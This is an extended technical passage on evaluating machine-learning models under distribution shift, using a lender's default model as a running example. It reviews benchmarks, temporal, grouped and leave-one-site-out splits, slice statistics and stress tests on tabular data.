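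Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, the values in their simulation, a model with 90% accuracy falls to about 81.5%, and one with 95% falls to about 87.5%. Both lose a good deal of accuracy, but the second is still the better choice.

The approximation requires that the direction of the push have nothing to do with the model, so it fails if someone who knows the models chooses the direction, as a fraudster might. It also requires many inputs, because the possible error shrinks only with the square root of their number. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. For a loan table with 38 columns, the margin of error would be about nine times as wide, other things being equal, so the result is much weaker for tables than for images.

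Even so, the result is a serious argument for selecting on accuracy, because wherever the line holds, a tool that searches only for accuracy also finds the models that will do best after the shift.

### Exceptions to the line

Miller and colleagues reported several exceptions. In the most worrying one, models were trained to detect breast cancer that had spread, based on tissue slides, and the second test set came from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on slides from the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

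Noise caused another exception. R² fell to 0.44 when the team added random noise independently to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 images, but it was 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images. Their theory predicts this difference, because independent noise changes the shape of the clouds and matched noise only enlarges them. In a third case, photographs of wild animals from unfamiliar cameras, R² was 0.88 for models pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models trained from scratch.

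In these cases, accuracy is a weak guide, and it can also be misleading. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found several real datasets on which the models that did better out of distribution did worse in distribution, as they report in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They also point out that many studies can't detect such an inverse correlation because they follow the common advice to keep only the models with the best in-distribution scores, which discards the models that would have done best after the shift.

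Wrong labels and irrelevant inputs can together cause this, as *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed with experiments and a proof for linear classifiers. Suppose some of the lender's old loans have the wrong outcome on file, and the table has dozens of columns unrelated to default. A flexible model can fit the wrong outcomes by giving weight to those columns. The weights do little harm while the columns vary as they did in training, but much more once the columns change.

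### TableShift and WhyShift

Most of this evidence comes from images. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, looked for the same linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy in tabular data. Their benchmark has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from fields such as finance, health and education. For each task, they trained models on some groups, such as certain regions or schools, and also tested them on groups left out of training. They compared 19 methods, tuned each with 100 trials per task, and kept the version that was most accurate on validation data from the training groups, much as an AutoML tool would.

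The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy was 0.81. No method consistently beat gradient-boosted trees, a standard choice for tabular data. Methods designed for robustness narrowed the gap between the two accuracies, but mostly by lowering in-distribution accuracy, without improving OOD accuracy.

The tuned boosted trees lost 1.25 percentage points of accuracy when predicting high income in a new region, and 34.5 points when predicting pupils' answers in new schools. In the task closest to the lender's, predicting repayment of home-equity credit lines (HELOC), they lost 22.6 points on borrowers in a different band of an outside risk estimate. Accuracy tended to fall more where the share of each outcome changed more (a correlation of 0.71). Gardner and colleagues found no clear relationship between the fall in accuracy and their measure of concept shift.

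The 0.81 correlation needs careful interpretation because it pools all tasks and methods. Some tasks are easier than others both before and after the shift, which alone would produce a strong correlation. The lender has only one task and needs to know whether the better of its own candidates will still be better next year.

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, come closer to that question, since they examine each shift separately. Their collection of shifts, WhyShift, uses five tabular datasets from the American census and traffic records. They trained 22 algorithms with 200 settings each and measured how well accuracy in the original place or period predicted accuracy in the new one. They also estimated how much of the fall in accuracy came from concept shift, using the decomposition from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution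 Shift*, which the first section mentioned. The results for seven of the shifts were:

| Prediction task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share of fall from concept shift | R² of old and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
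| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift artificially, by changing the mix of ages, because they found few natural shifts that consisted mainly of covariate shift. The two shifts with little or no concept shift have the highest R², and in the other five, accuracy before the shift is a poor guide to accuracy after it. More concept shift doesn't always mean a lower R², though. The drop in accuracy on the taxi data came entirely from concept shift, yet R² is higher there than in the other four shifts where concept shift dominated. Seven hand-picked shifts are enough to show that the linear relationship between accuracy before and after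 a shift can fail on ordinary tabular data, but too few to predict R² from the amount of concept shift.

Concept shift was also common beyond these seven. Among 169 pairs of places or periods with a fall of more than 8 points, it accounted for most of the fall in 80% of pairs according to the paper's introduction, and 87.2% according to its results. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because tables leave out relevant information. A photograph of a dog usually contains everything needed to label it a dog, but a loan file doesn't record whether the applicant's employer is about to close. If closures become more common, applicants with the same files as before become riskier.

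The two benchmarks measure different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about concept shift. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that they use "label shift" for any change in the share of each outcome, and such a change can also accompany covariate or concept shift. In many of their tasks, they also divided people by characteristics such as disability, poverty or estimated risk, while Liu and colleagues mostly compared places. Neither study can show how common each type of shift is in lending.

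*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in August 2025) expands the WhyShift study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 90,000 configurations, and supports its main finding. Concept shift was still the most common type of shift, and algorithms designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. For those algorithms, the choice of underlying model and its settings mattered more than the details of the robustness method.

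### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models arrived after these benchmarks. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them, with default settings, on three TableShift tasks: repayment of home-equity credit lines, raised lead levels in children's blood, and voting. They report that AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, most on the lead task and least on voting, and conclude that models with higher in-distribution scores still tended to have higher out-of-distribution scores.

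These gaps are much smaller than the 22.6-point fall that Gardner and colleagues found on the credit-line task, but this doesn't show that foundation models are more robust than boosted trees, because the two studies used different measures. AUC measures only ranking, so a change in the default rate alone doesn't affect it but can change accuracy a great deal.

The evidence for the correlation is also limited. Loza and colleagues judged it from scatter plots and report no correlation coefficient, and two of the nine models, TabFM and LimiX, required too much computation to run on the voting data. On the credit-line task, all nine models had in-distribution AUCs between 0.70 and 0.74, and their ranking changed after the shift. Two versions of TabICL had middling AUCs before the shift but the highest afterward, while Mitra's AUC fell the most.

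Even the models' ranking before the shift is uncertain, because that test set had only 278 loans. If defaulters and repayers were equally common, an AUC of 0.72 on that many loans would have a standard error of about 0.03, nearly as large as the whole range of the models' scores. The differences between models are somewhat more reliable than that because all the models were tested on the same loans, but a lender could not confidently pick the best one from these scores.

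### Falls in performance and changes in ranking

The studies so far mix two questions: how far performance falls after a shift, and whether the best model before the shift is still the best afterwards. A lender needs to answer the first to decide whether any model is good enough to use, but only the second matters for choosing among models, as an invented example with three models shows.

| | Error on old loans | Error after shift 1 | Error after shift 2 |
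|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9% | 15% | 13% |
| Model B | 10% | 16% | 12% |
| Model C | 11% | 17% | 11.5% |

Shift 1 lowers every model's accuracy more than Shift 2 does, but model A, which the lender chose based on its old loans, is still the best of the three. Shift 2 reverses the ranking, leaving A 1.5 percentage points less accurate than C.

Choosing the candidate with the lowest loss on selection data works after a shift if the candidates' order stays roughly the same, however much their losses rise. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) measure how well the order holds using rank transfer, the rank correlation between the candidates' losses on selection data and their losses in use. They trained 48 neural networks with different settings for each of several biology problems, and repeated this many times.

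On the tasks involving properties of small molecules, rank transfer was 0.44 to 0.77. In one of these, the team deliberately made the deployment data unlike the training data. The selected model's average error was 0.650, compared with 0.568 on a random split, but rank transfer was still 0.72, so accuracy remained a useful guide.

On a task of predicting how well variants of a protein function, rank transfer was −0.10. The training data contained only variants from the worse half, all of which were worse than every variant in the deployment data. The models therefore had to extrapolate, and selection data from the training range could not test how well they did so. The network that did best in deployment was four times as wide as the one chosen by selection score, with about twice the learning rate and less regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple). Its mean squared error was 20.58,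 about 10% lower than the chosen network's 22.92.

Rank transfer was also close to zero, at 0.01, on a second protein task, but this hardly mattered because there was rarely a good network to select. In 18 of 20 repetitions, none of the networks that passed the team's checks did better than always predicting the average of the training data, so a better selection method would not have helped.

Choosing the model whose performance falls least can mean choosing a poor one. A model's loss in use is its training loss plus the gap between the two, and a poor model can have a small gap. For example, a model that predicts the same value for everyone may perform almost as well after a shift as before, because it had learned almost nothing. Nagarsekar and colleagues had this problem with a measure computed from the trained network itself. It correlated with the gap on most tasks, but it did not reliably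 pick better models, and on the second protein task it favoured networks that gave nearly constant predictions. The robustness methods in TableShift that narrowed the gap by lowering in-distribution accuracy have a milder version of the same weakness.

A small drop in performance is still a good sign when the model also outperforms its rivals after the shift. *Rethinking GA²Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) compared LightGBM, a widely used form of gradient-boosted trees, with a model that adds up smooth curves for single inputs and pairs of inputs. The researchers tested both on 40 regression datasets, removing regions of the input space from the training data and keeping them for testing. The additive model's performance dropped less than LightGBM's (p = 0.006), and the researchers report that it also performed better after the shift. LightGBM is among the strongest models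 on their ordinary benchmark, but that advantage did not carry over to the shifted data. The test was artificial, however, because an automated search had made the missing regions progressively harder to predict.

The amount of data can also affect whether the ranking holds. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, trained models on 10,000 to about ten million rows from eight large tabular datasets. They tuned the models twice, once on held-out rows from the training distribution and once on rows closer to the conditions of use, usually from a later period. With small training sets, the choice of tuning rows made little difference to out-of-distribution performance. From about a million rows, neural networks tuned on in-distribution rows kept improving in distribution but got worse out of distribution on several tasks, including weather, flight delays and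 cooking times. LightGBM had a milder form of the same problem.

This seems to be because the two kinds of selection data favour different models. In a separate experiment with 95,700 neural networks, larger networks did better in distribution, and their advantage grew with the amount of training data. Out of distribution, increasing network size beyond about 100,000 parameters brought little or no consistent gain on most datasets. When Rubachev and colleagues tuned on rows closer to the conditions of use, out-of-distribution performance generally held steady or improved as the training data grew.

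## Testing on later periods, new sites and separate groups

The most direct way to test robustness before release is to hold out data that differ from the training data in the same way that future data will. A lender that will use its model next year can train it on older loans and test it on newer ones. If the lender plans to open in a new region, it can leave an existing region out of training and test the model on it.

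### Matching the test to the use

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, recommend that before choosing a split, analysts decide what will be new when the model is used. Only the record may be new, or the person, the device, the site or the period may be new too. The right split depends on how the model will be used as well as on the data. An analyst looking for fraud among past transactions can test on a random sample of them, as *Beyond IID* (2026) points out, but a company that wants to block new fraud has to test on later transactions.

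Each kind of test is invalid if information about the test cases reaches the model during training or selection. This leakage makes the score overestimate how well the model will perform in use.

| Test | What the validator holds out | What the score estimates | A common leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal split | All cases after a cutoff date | Performance on future cases | Outcomes or corrected records that did not exist at the cutoff |
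| Grouped split | Every record of some people, devices or companies | Performance on entities absent from training | Other records of the same entity in the training data |
| Leave-one-site-out | Every record from one site, for each site in turn | Performance at a new site | Settings tuned on the site left out |
| Slice | Nothing extra, since it scores one type of test case separately | Performance on that type of case | Slices chosen after seeing the test results |

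Some types of data leakage matter much more than others. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured their effects on 2,047 tabular datasets. Scaling the inputs with statistics from the whole dataset, a mistake that textbooks stress, changed the average AUC by at most 0.005. Picking the best of several models by their test scores inflated AUC by 0.040 on average.

### Later periods

A temporal split trains a model on cases before a cutoff date and tests it on cases after that date. When outcomes arrive late, it also needs a gap between the two periods. Suppose the lender counts a loan as defaulted if the borrower stops paying within 12 months, and it trains a model on 1 January 2024. Loans issued during 2023 have not yet run for 12 months, so for a realistic test the lender would train on loans issued up to the end of 2022, skip 2023, and test on loans issued in 2024. Without the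 gap, the training data would include defaults that happened in 2024, after the model was supposedly trained. The retailer that Duan and colleagues studied had the same one-year delay, and its model was already out of date when it was deployed.

The inputs need the same care, because a table built from today's records may include corrections that staff made after the decision, as the Michigan hospital's data warehouse did.

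A single cutoff tests only one stretch of time, so validators often use a rolling origin, repeatedly moving the cutoff forward, retraining and testing on the next period. Liu (2026) shows in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* why one cutoff isn't enough. Three models predicted which of 40 million online advertisements, shown over ten days, people would click. Liu trained them on five days and tested them on each of the next four, then moved both periods forward by a day. Liu also used a random split of the same data for comparison.

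At the earlier cutoff, the random split gave an AUC about 0.014 higher than the test on the next day. At the later cutoff, the two differed by less than 0.001. The random split had 20% more training rows than the earlier temporal split, which may explain part of the gap there. Calibration differed more consistently, with the random split giving a smaller calibration error than the temporal test in 22 of 24 comparisons. The temporal test's calibration error did not grow steadily with distance from the training days.

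Random splits are not always misleading. Roth found that ignoring time raised AUC by an average of 0.023 on 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, but made almost no difference on datasets without real drift.

### Time splits on industrial tables

Researchers who compare tabular methods mostly use random splits, often because the datasets lack the timestamps needed for a temporal split. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) checked 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks and found leaks in 11. Among the datasets without such problems, 53 may drift over time, but only 15 have timestamps.

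Rubachev and colleagues then assembled eight timestamped industry datasets, covering tasks such as loan default, insurance quotes and delivery times. To compare temporal and random splits, they made three of each, with the same sizes, and trained four kinds of model on every split from 15 random starting points. Scores varied more from one starting point to another on the temporal test sets. XGBoost, a popular form of gradient-boosted trees, also lost some of its lead over neural networks under temporal splits on six of the eight datasets, though not on the loan-default one. The researchers suggest that boosted trees may exploit leaks across time that a random split allows.

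In TabReD's full comparison on temporal splits, boosted trees were still among the best methods, along with a simple neural network that re-encodes its numerical inputs. A lender that had chosen boosted trees on a random split would still have made a reasonable choice. Some newer methods that had done well on older benchmarks did worse, especially those that look up similar training rows to make a prediction. This may be because old rows predict new cases poorly, or because TabReD's tables have many more columns than most benchmarks, including noisy and near-duplicate ones. The experiments don't separate the two explanations.

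Researchers have not agreed on how to train and test models on tabular data that changes over time. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) compares TabReD's data split with a random split and a new temporal split. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) notes that no standard training protocol exists, and describes temporal shifts in tabular data as mostly concept shifts.

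### Measuring decay over many years

Much of this work follows the pattern of *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of six tasks that use photographs, satellite images, patient records and text. One of its two tests trains a model on data from before a single cutoff date and tests it on later data. The other updates the model at every time step and tests it on the next few steps. With a single cutoff, the AUC for predicting deaths in hospital was 0.909 on held-out patients from the training years and 0.729 on later patients. Accuracy at sorting news headlines fell from 79.4% to 70.4%.

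The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, which overstates the loss for a standard model. The six drops listed for ordinary training average about 11.5 points, or 15% of the starting scores. The decline was also not always steady. Models that classified the sex of pupils in American yearbook photographs did better on pictures from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986.

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) extends the approach to a matrix of training and test periods. Each row is a model trained on all data up to one period, and each column is a test period, so the matrix shows how performance changes with distance forward or backward in time. On two of the three datasets, the kinds of model that were most accurate within the training period lost the most accuracy afterwards. On the yearbook photographs, the accuracy of the best convolutional networks fell from about 93% to 79%,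 while that of a small plain network fell from 69% to 62%.

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust. This is true by their definition, which measures robustness by how much accuracy falls. But the convolutional networks were still 17 points more accurate on average in later years, and lost their advantage only in the most distant ones. They are therefore the better choice for anyone who retrains every year or two.

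### Records from the same person

If one person supplies many records, a random split puts some of them in the training data and others in the test data. The model can then score well by recognising the person. A grouped split prevents this by keeping all of a person's records in the same set.

*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) compared ways of splitting voice recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease into training and test sets. The AUC was 0.892 when the recordings were split at random and 0.780 when they were split by person. In a stricter comparison that changed only the grouping, it fell from 0.892 to 0.693. The 95% interval for that difference was 0.087 to 0.330 by one method and −0.021 to 0.371 by another, which compared the averages of the folds. The second interval is wide partly because some test folds contained only one or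 two healthy people, so the direction of the bias is much clearer than its size.

The number of people also limits how precise the score can be. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 short segments of brain recordings from 30 people, where the sample size for a claim about new people is 30. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) makes the same point about drone radio recordings cut into segments. Repeating cross-validation many times doesn't help, because it gives a more stable estimate of the wrong quantity.

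The lender has a version of this problem if people borrow more than once. A temporal split does not solve it, since a borrower from 2022 may return in 2024. The lender doesn't have to remove returning borrowers, because the deployed model will score them too. The lender can evaluate the model separately on returning and new borrowers, then weight the two results by the mix it expects.

### New sites

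In a leave-one-site-out test, the validator trains the model on all sites but one, tests it on the site left out, and repeats this for each site. A random split of pooled data can't replace this test, because it puts data from every site in the training set.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) made this kind of test common with a benchmark of ten datasets whose test cases come from new hospitals, cameras, users or periods. On tissue slides, the average accuracy at detecting tumours was 93.2% on held-out slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from a new hospital. Miller and colleagues found that, on this same task, accuracy at the training hospitals did little to predict accuracy at the new one. To avoid tuning on the test sites, Koh and colleagues chose the models' settings using data from a third, separate set of sites.

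A lower score at a new site doesn't prove that the change of site caused it, because the new site's cases may be harder. Suppose the lender's model errs on 9% of loans at home and 15% in a new region. If a model trained with plenty of loans from that region still errs on 14% there, the shift accounts for only one of the six points. Koh and colleagues made this comparison where they had enough data. On satellite images, a standard model was right 32.3% of the time in its worst region. Adding images from the test period to the training data raised accuracy on the same test images to 48.6%, so 16.3 points of the error were avoidable in principle. They did not make this comparison for the tumour slides in their headline results, so some of that 22.9-point fall may reflect harder slides.

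Averages over a few sites are also very imprecise. Suppose the lender leaves each of its five regions out of training in turn, and the error rates on the left-out regions are 8%, 9%, 9%, 10% and 24%. The average is 12%, with a standard 95% interval of about 4% to 20%. That interval is only for the average across regions, and the next region could resemble the one at 24%, so the lender should look at all five numbers and find out what is different about the worst region.

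WILDS and Wild-Time can't show how often new sites or periods cause trouble, because their creators chose datasets on which performance dropped. Koh and colleagues also list real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including a change of users and period in Yelp reviews and a change of location in driving images.

### New phones, new people and 34 months underground

Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, ran several of these tests on the same system. They trained neural networks to locate a person in a mine from a smartphone's magnetic sensor, since minerals in the rock distort the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently at each place. Two people walked through a historic silver mine in Germany carrying three phones in one holder. The networks chose among 95 classes, most of which combined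 a 25-metre stretch of gallery with a walking direction.

The team measured macro precision, which is the share of the model's predictions of each class that are correct, averaged across classes with equal weight. Guessing would score about 0.01. They trained 112 configurations, each a combination of inputs and settings, under three data splits.

| What the test data contained | Median macro precision |
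|---|---|
| Randomly chosen stretches of the same recordings | 0.992 |
| A phone absent from training | 0.797 |
| A person and a phone absent from training | 0.532 |

Much of the random split's advantage came from leakage. The networks' input windows were up to 700 measurements (14 seconds) long, and a new window could start one measurement after the last. Two 700-measurement windows that close together share 699 measurements, so nearly every test window had a near-copy in the training data. When the team increased the step between windows from 2 measurements to 100, the random-split score fell by a median of 0.256 in 14 matched pairs, though some of that fall came from having fewer training windows.

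The random split was also a poor guide to which configuration to choose. Its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the ranking on a new phone and 0.30 with the ranking on a new person. These weak correlations came entirely from 16 configurations whose only input was the total strength of the magnetic field and which failed every test. Without them, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.11, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, the correlations were −0.56 and −0.65, so those with higher random-split scores tended to do worse on a new phone or person.

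The phone's orientation helps explain this. Adding it to the three components of the magnetic field raised the median score on the random split by 0.167, but lowered it by 0.087 on a new phone and by 0.049 on a new person. The orientation presumably reflects how a particular person held the phones.

By contrast, the configurations ranked similarly on a new phone and on a new person, with a correlation of 0.89, or 0.82 without the failed configurations. Choosing a configuration by its score on a new phone would therefore have worked fairly well for a new person. However, the two tests overlap, because the new person's data also came from a held-out phone.

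The training schedule also differed between the random split and the others, but Platte and colleagues estimate its effect at about 0.007, far too little to explain the gaps. The main weakness is that each mine had only two people, so the 0.532 comes from testing on a single newcomer. In a second mine, a former uranium mine, the best scores were 0.999 on the random split, 0.826 on a new phone and 0.611 on a new person. The two people there carried different phones, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of phone and person.

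After 34 months, the team returned to the silver mine and tested the unchanged models. The person whose data they had held out carried a phone that had not been on sale when the models were trained. Only 42 of the 95 classes were still accessible. On those classes, models trained without this person's data had a median precision of 0.422 with the best inputs, about 18 times the chance level.

Counted over all 95 classes, the same result was 0.187, down 47 points from 0.656 in the original new-person test. Half of that fall, 23.5 points, came from 53 classes that could no longer occur. Also accepting the neighbouring stretch of gallery as correct recovered another 21.4 points. Some boundaries had moved because the team rebuilt the location markers from old plans, but random guessing would also have gained about half as much from the looser rule. Platte and colleagues therefore claim only that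 real changes in the magnetic signals lowered the score by at most 23.4 points. The result also comes from only two walks through the mine.

A score that covers only the surviving classes can leave out another kind of error, in which a model places the user in an inaccessible part of the mine. The models with the best inputs did this in 18% of predictions, and models with a different set of inputs did so in 43%.

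Training under a stricter split did not make the models last longer. Across the 112 matched configurations, median precision after 34 months was 0.333 for models from the random split, 0.342 for those from the new-phone split and 0.343 for those from the new-person split. The stricter tests gave more realistic forecasts, but even the new-person test's median forecast of 0.532 was too optimistic.

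Platte and colleagues also trained some configurations many times. One collapsed in 34 of 77 runs, predicting the same class for every input. Its average score was still about 30 times the chance level, so it would have passed a test of the average. They propose judging a configuration by the score that 95% of its runs exceed. The chance that n runs all miss the worst 5% is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59, so they recommend at least 59 runs. In their case, that would take 22 hours on one graphics processor.

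### How much a slice can show

Slice tests need no new split. The validator scores part of the test data separately, such as one region, one product or one type of customer. Suppose the lender's latest test data include 200 self-employed applicants and the model errs on 50 of them, or 25%. The standard error of that rate is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.031

and the 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 19% to 31%. Halving its width would take four times as many applicants. If the 200 applications came from only 50 people, and the model was always right or always wrong about a given person, the interval would run from 13% to 37%.

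The simple formula fails for very small slices because it gives zero uncertainty when a slice has no errors. Platte and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which works for any sample size. If nine out of nine runs succeed, we can be 99% confident only that the true success rate is above 55%.

Intervals from cross-validation can also be too narrow. The usual method treats the fold scores as independent, although the models behind them share most of their training data. Roth found that nominal 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true value only 55% of the time.

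Testing many slices produces false alarms. If the lender checks 40 slices at the 5% level and none has a real problem, it should expect two false alarms. If the slices are also independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The worst slice will also look worse than it is. If the true error rate is 9% in all 40 slices and each has 200 loans, the highest measured rate will typically be about 13% by chance.

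The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 40 slices, the interval for the self-employed widens to about 15% to 35%. This makes false alarms rare, but the lender is more likely to miss a real problem. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Roth applied to 29 experiments, is less strict, since it limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices flagged. The lender can also search for weak slices in one dataset and then test only the worst few on fresh data. Slices that matter, such as the self-employed, should be named in advance, so that a search through hundreds of others doesn't weaken their tests.

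### When the next shift is different

These tests all use past changes, which can become a poor guide within a day, as Liu's advertising data show. Before each test day, Liu corrected the models' probabilities using data from the preceding six hours. The correction made calibration worse in 14 to 17 of 48 cases, depending on the random seed. In one temporal test, the simplest model's predicted click rate was 0.7 percentage points too low in the last six hours of one day, so a correction based on those hours would raise its predictions. The next day, its predictions were 0.3 points too high even without the correction.

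Fitting the correction on 12 hours instead of 6 cut the failures to between 3 and 5 out of 36, but failures became more common again at 24 hours. Liu could not have known in advance from the data which length to choose.

Repeating a temporal split with cutoff dates spread over several years gives a validator more past shifts to compare, and the spread between them is a rough guide to how much the next one could vary. These tests can't cover a kind of event that the records don't contain. For example, an American lender with loans from 2013 to 2019 could run every temporal split those years allow without testing its model in a recession.

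## Stress tests that alter the inputs or the mix of cases

A lender whose records don't cover a recession can still simulate some of a recession's effects. More applicants might be self-employed, and more files might have missing or out-of-date incomes. A stress test does this by changing the test data. The validator can alter the values in individual files, or keep the values and give some files more weight than others, which changes the mix of applicants.

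### Faults at graded severity

*CURED* (Chandler, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in a table by its type, rate and mechanism. The type is what happens to a value. A number may be ten times too large because someone recorded the wrong unit, or a typist may hit "j" instead of "h". The rate is the share of cells with errors. The mechanism determines where the errors fall. Incomes might go missing at random, mostly for self-employed applicants, or mostly for applicants with high incomes. Even with the same type and rate of error, these three cases could do very different amounts of harm to the model.

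The test itself follows the same steps for any fault:

1. Score the finished model on the unaltered test data.
2. Choose a fault and several levels of severity.
3. Apply the fault at one level to a copy of the test inputs, leave the outcomes alone, and run the copy through the whole pipeline and the model.
4. Repeat with different random choices of cells, and average the scores.
5. Do the same at the other levels, and plot performance against severity.

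A severity curve plots a model's performance against the severity of a fault. A lender can mark the lowest performance it would accept and read off how severe the fault has to be before the model falls below that level.

The severity of a change should be comparable across columns. *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), which tests ways of finding anomalies in tables, adds noise only to the test data and scales it to each column's standard deviation in the training data, so that ages and incomes are disturbed to a similar degree.

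Altering the training data instead tests whether a developer can still build a good model from bad records. Maurino (2025), in *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment*, put errors into 30% or 50% of the training data from a public set of loans and then trained ten kinds of model. Some errors raised the F1 score by as much as 17%. Only 22% of the loans had defaulted, and F1 can rise simply because a model flags more loans as risky, so the rise doesn't mean the errors made the records more informative.

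### Removing columns

A model can lose a whole column of data when a sensor fails or a supplier stops providing a field. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 12 datasets with missing columns. They trained each model on all the columns, then removed some from the test data and replaced each with its average in the training data, or its most common value if it held categories. The table gives the average fall in accuracy on the four datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, as a percentage of each model's original accuracy. MLP is a plain neural network, and TabLLM is a language model adapted to tables.

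| Columns removed | LightGBM | CatBoost | MLP | TabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| 40% | 19.2% | 10.5% | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| 60% | 24.9% | 15.5% | 10.7% | 5.6% |
| 80% | 31.0% | 23.8% | 18.5% | 6.6% |
| 100% | 35.3% | 33.2% | 27.1% | 8.0% |

LightGBM and CatBoost are both gradient-boosted trees, but LightGBM lost nearly twice as much accuracy as CatBoost when 40% of the columns were replaced by their averages. The bottom row is only a reference point, because an ordinary model gives every applicant the same prediction once every column holds its average.

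As with other shifts, the model whose performance drops least is not necessarily the best one to use. On the regression tasks, CatBoost's error nearly doubled when 60% of the columns were missing, but it still ranked first because its original error was so low. On the yes-or-no tasks, however, XGBoost fell from third of the 24 models to 23rd when 40% of the columns were missing, while TabLLM rose from ninth to third. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models with better original performance also tend to do better after columns disappear. Their averages support this, but choosing a model by its original rank can still go badly wrong, as it would have with XGBoost.

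The more strongly the missing columns were correlated with the outcome, the more accuracy tended to fall (a correlation of 0.74). A validator with little time should therefore remove the most informative columns first.

Filling gaps with averages makes for a mild test. Cheng and colleagues avoided zeros because zeros would distort the data in a way unrelated to the missing column. But a real pipeline may fill gaps with zeros, as the lender's did when its join failed, so the test should fill them the same way the lender's pipeline does.

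Losing scattered cells usually does less harm than losing whole columns, because random gaps leave most people with some informative values. In *FlagGAM* (2026), which tests models on three tabular datasets, XGBoost's AUC fell by an average of 0.056 when half of the test cells were missing at random.

### Faults that follow a pattern

Missing values in real data are rarely random. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined 398 public census tables with missing values in more than 1,100 columns. For each column, they used the other columns to predict which values were missing. The predictions reached an F1 score above 0.9 for 91% of the columns.

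The tool SAVAGE searches for the pattern of errors in training data that most damages a model's performance. It starts with a simple rule, such as blanking out the incomes of people in some age range, and adjusts the range until performance falls as far as possible. It keeps the most damaging rules, adds another column to each, and repeats until the damage stops growing. The search takes a lot of computation because each attempt requires cleaning the corrupted data and retraining the model.

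With logistic regression, the patterns it found for missing values in under 10% of one column lowered the AUC by more than 0.05 for most of the cleaning methods tested, including two AutoML tools. Wrong outcome labels and the systematic exclusion of some people did more harm than missing values at the same rate. On a dataset about employee resignations, either fault at a rate of 25% brought the AUC below 0.45 for every method.

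These are worst cases, and some may be unlikely. To speed up the search, Zhu and colleagues required each pattern to depend on the outcome as well as on other columns. In lending, whether an income is missing would then depend partly on whether the borrower later defaulted. This can happen if staff complete a file only after a borrower falls behind, but a lender that records everything at application has little reason to worry about it. The result is a useful estimate of how bad a fault of a given size could be.

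### Edits that should not change the answer

Some tests can be run without knowing the actual outcomes. An invariance test checks that the predicted risk stays the same when a validator reorders the columns of a loan table or changes an application's reference number. A related test checks the direction of a change. For example, adding a missed payment to an applicant's file should not lower the predicted risk. Software engineers call both kinds metamorphic tests.

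Tabular foundation models can fail even the simplest of these tests. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that reordering a dataset's columns changed accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. The released models reduce the problem by averaging predictions over several orderings. Mitra, which does not encode column order, gave the same answer at least 99.5% of the time. In TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, removing the parts that encode column position made predictions identical under certain reorderings, with essentially no loss of accuracy.

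A harsher edit replaced each value with its rank within its column, which keeps the order of the values but loses their scale. It lowered accuracy by 8.0 points for TabPFNv2 and 10.1 for TabICLv2, but only 0.4 for Mitra, which already converts its inputs to a similar form. Whether losing the scale does harm depends on the column; an applicant's income rank, for example, doesn't show how much they earn.

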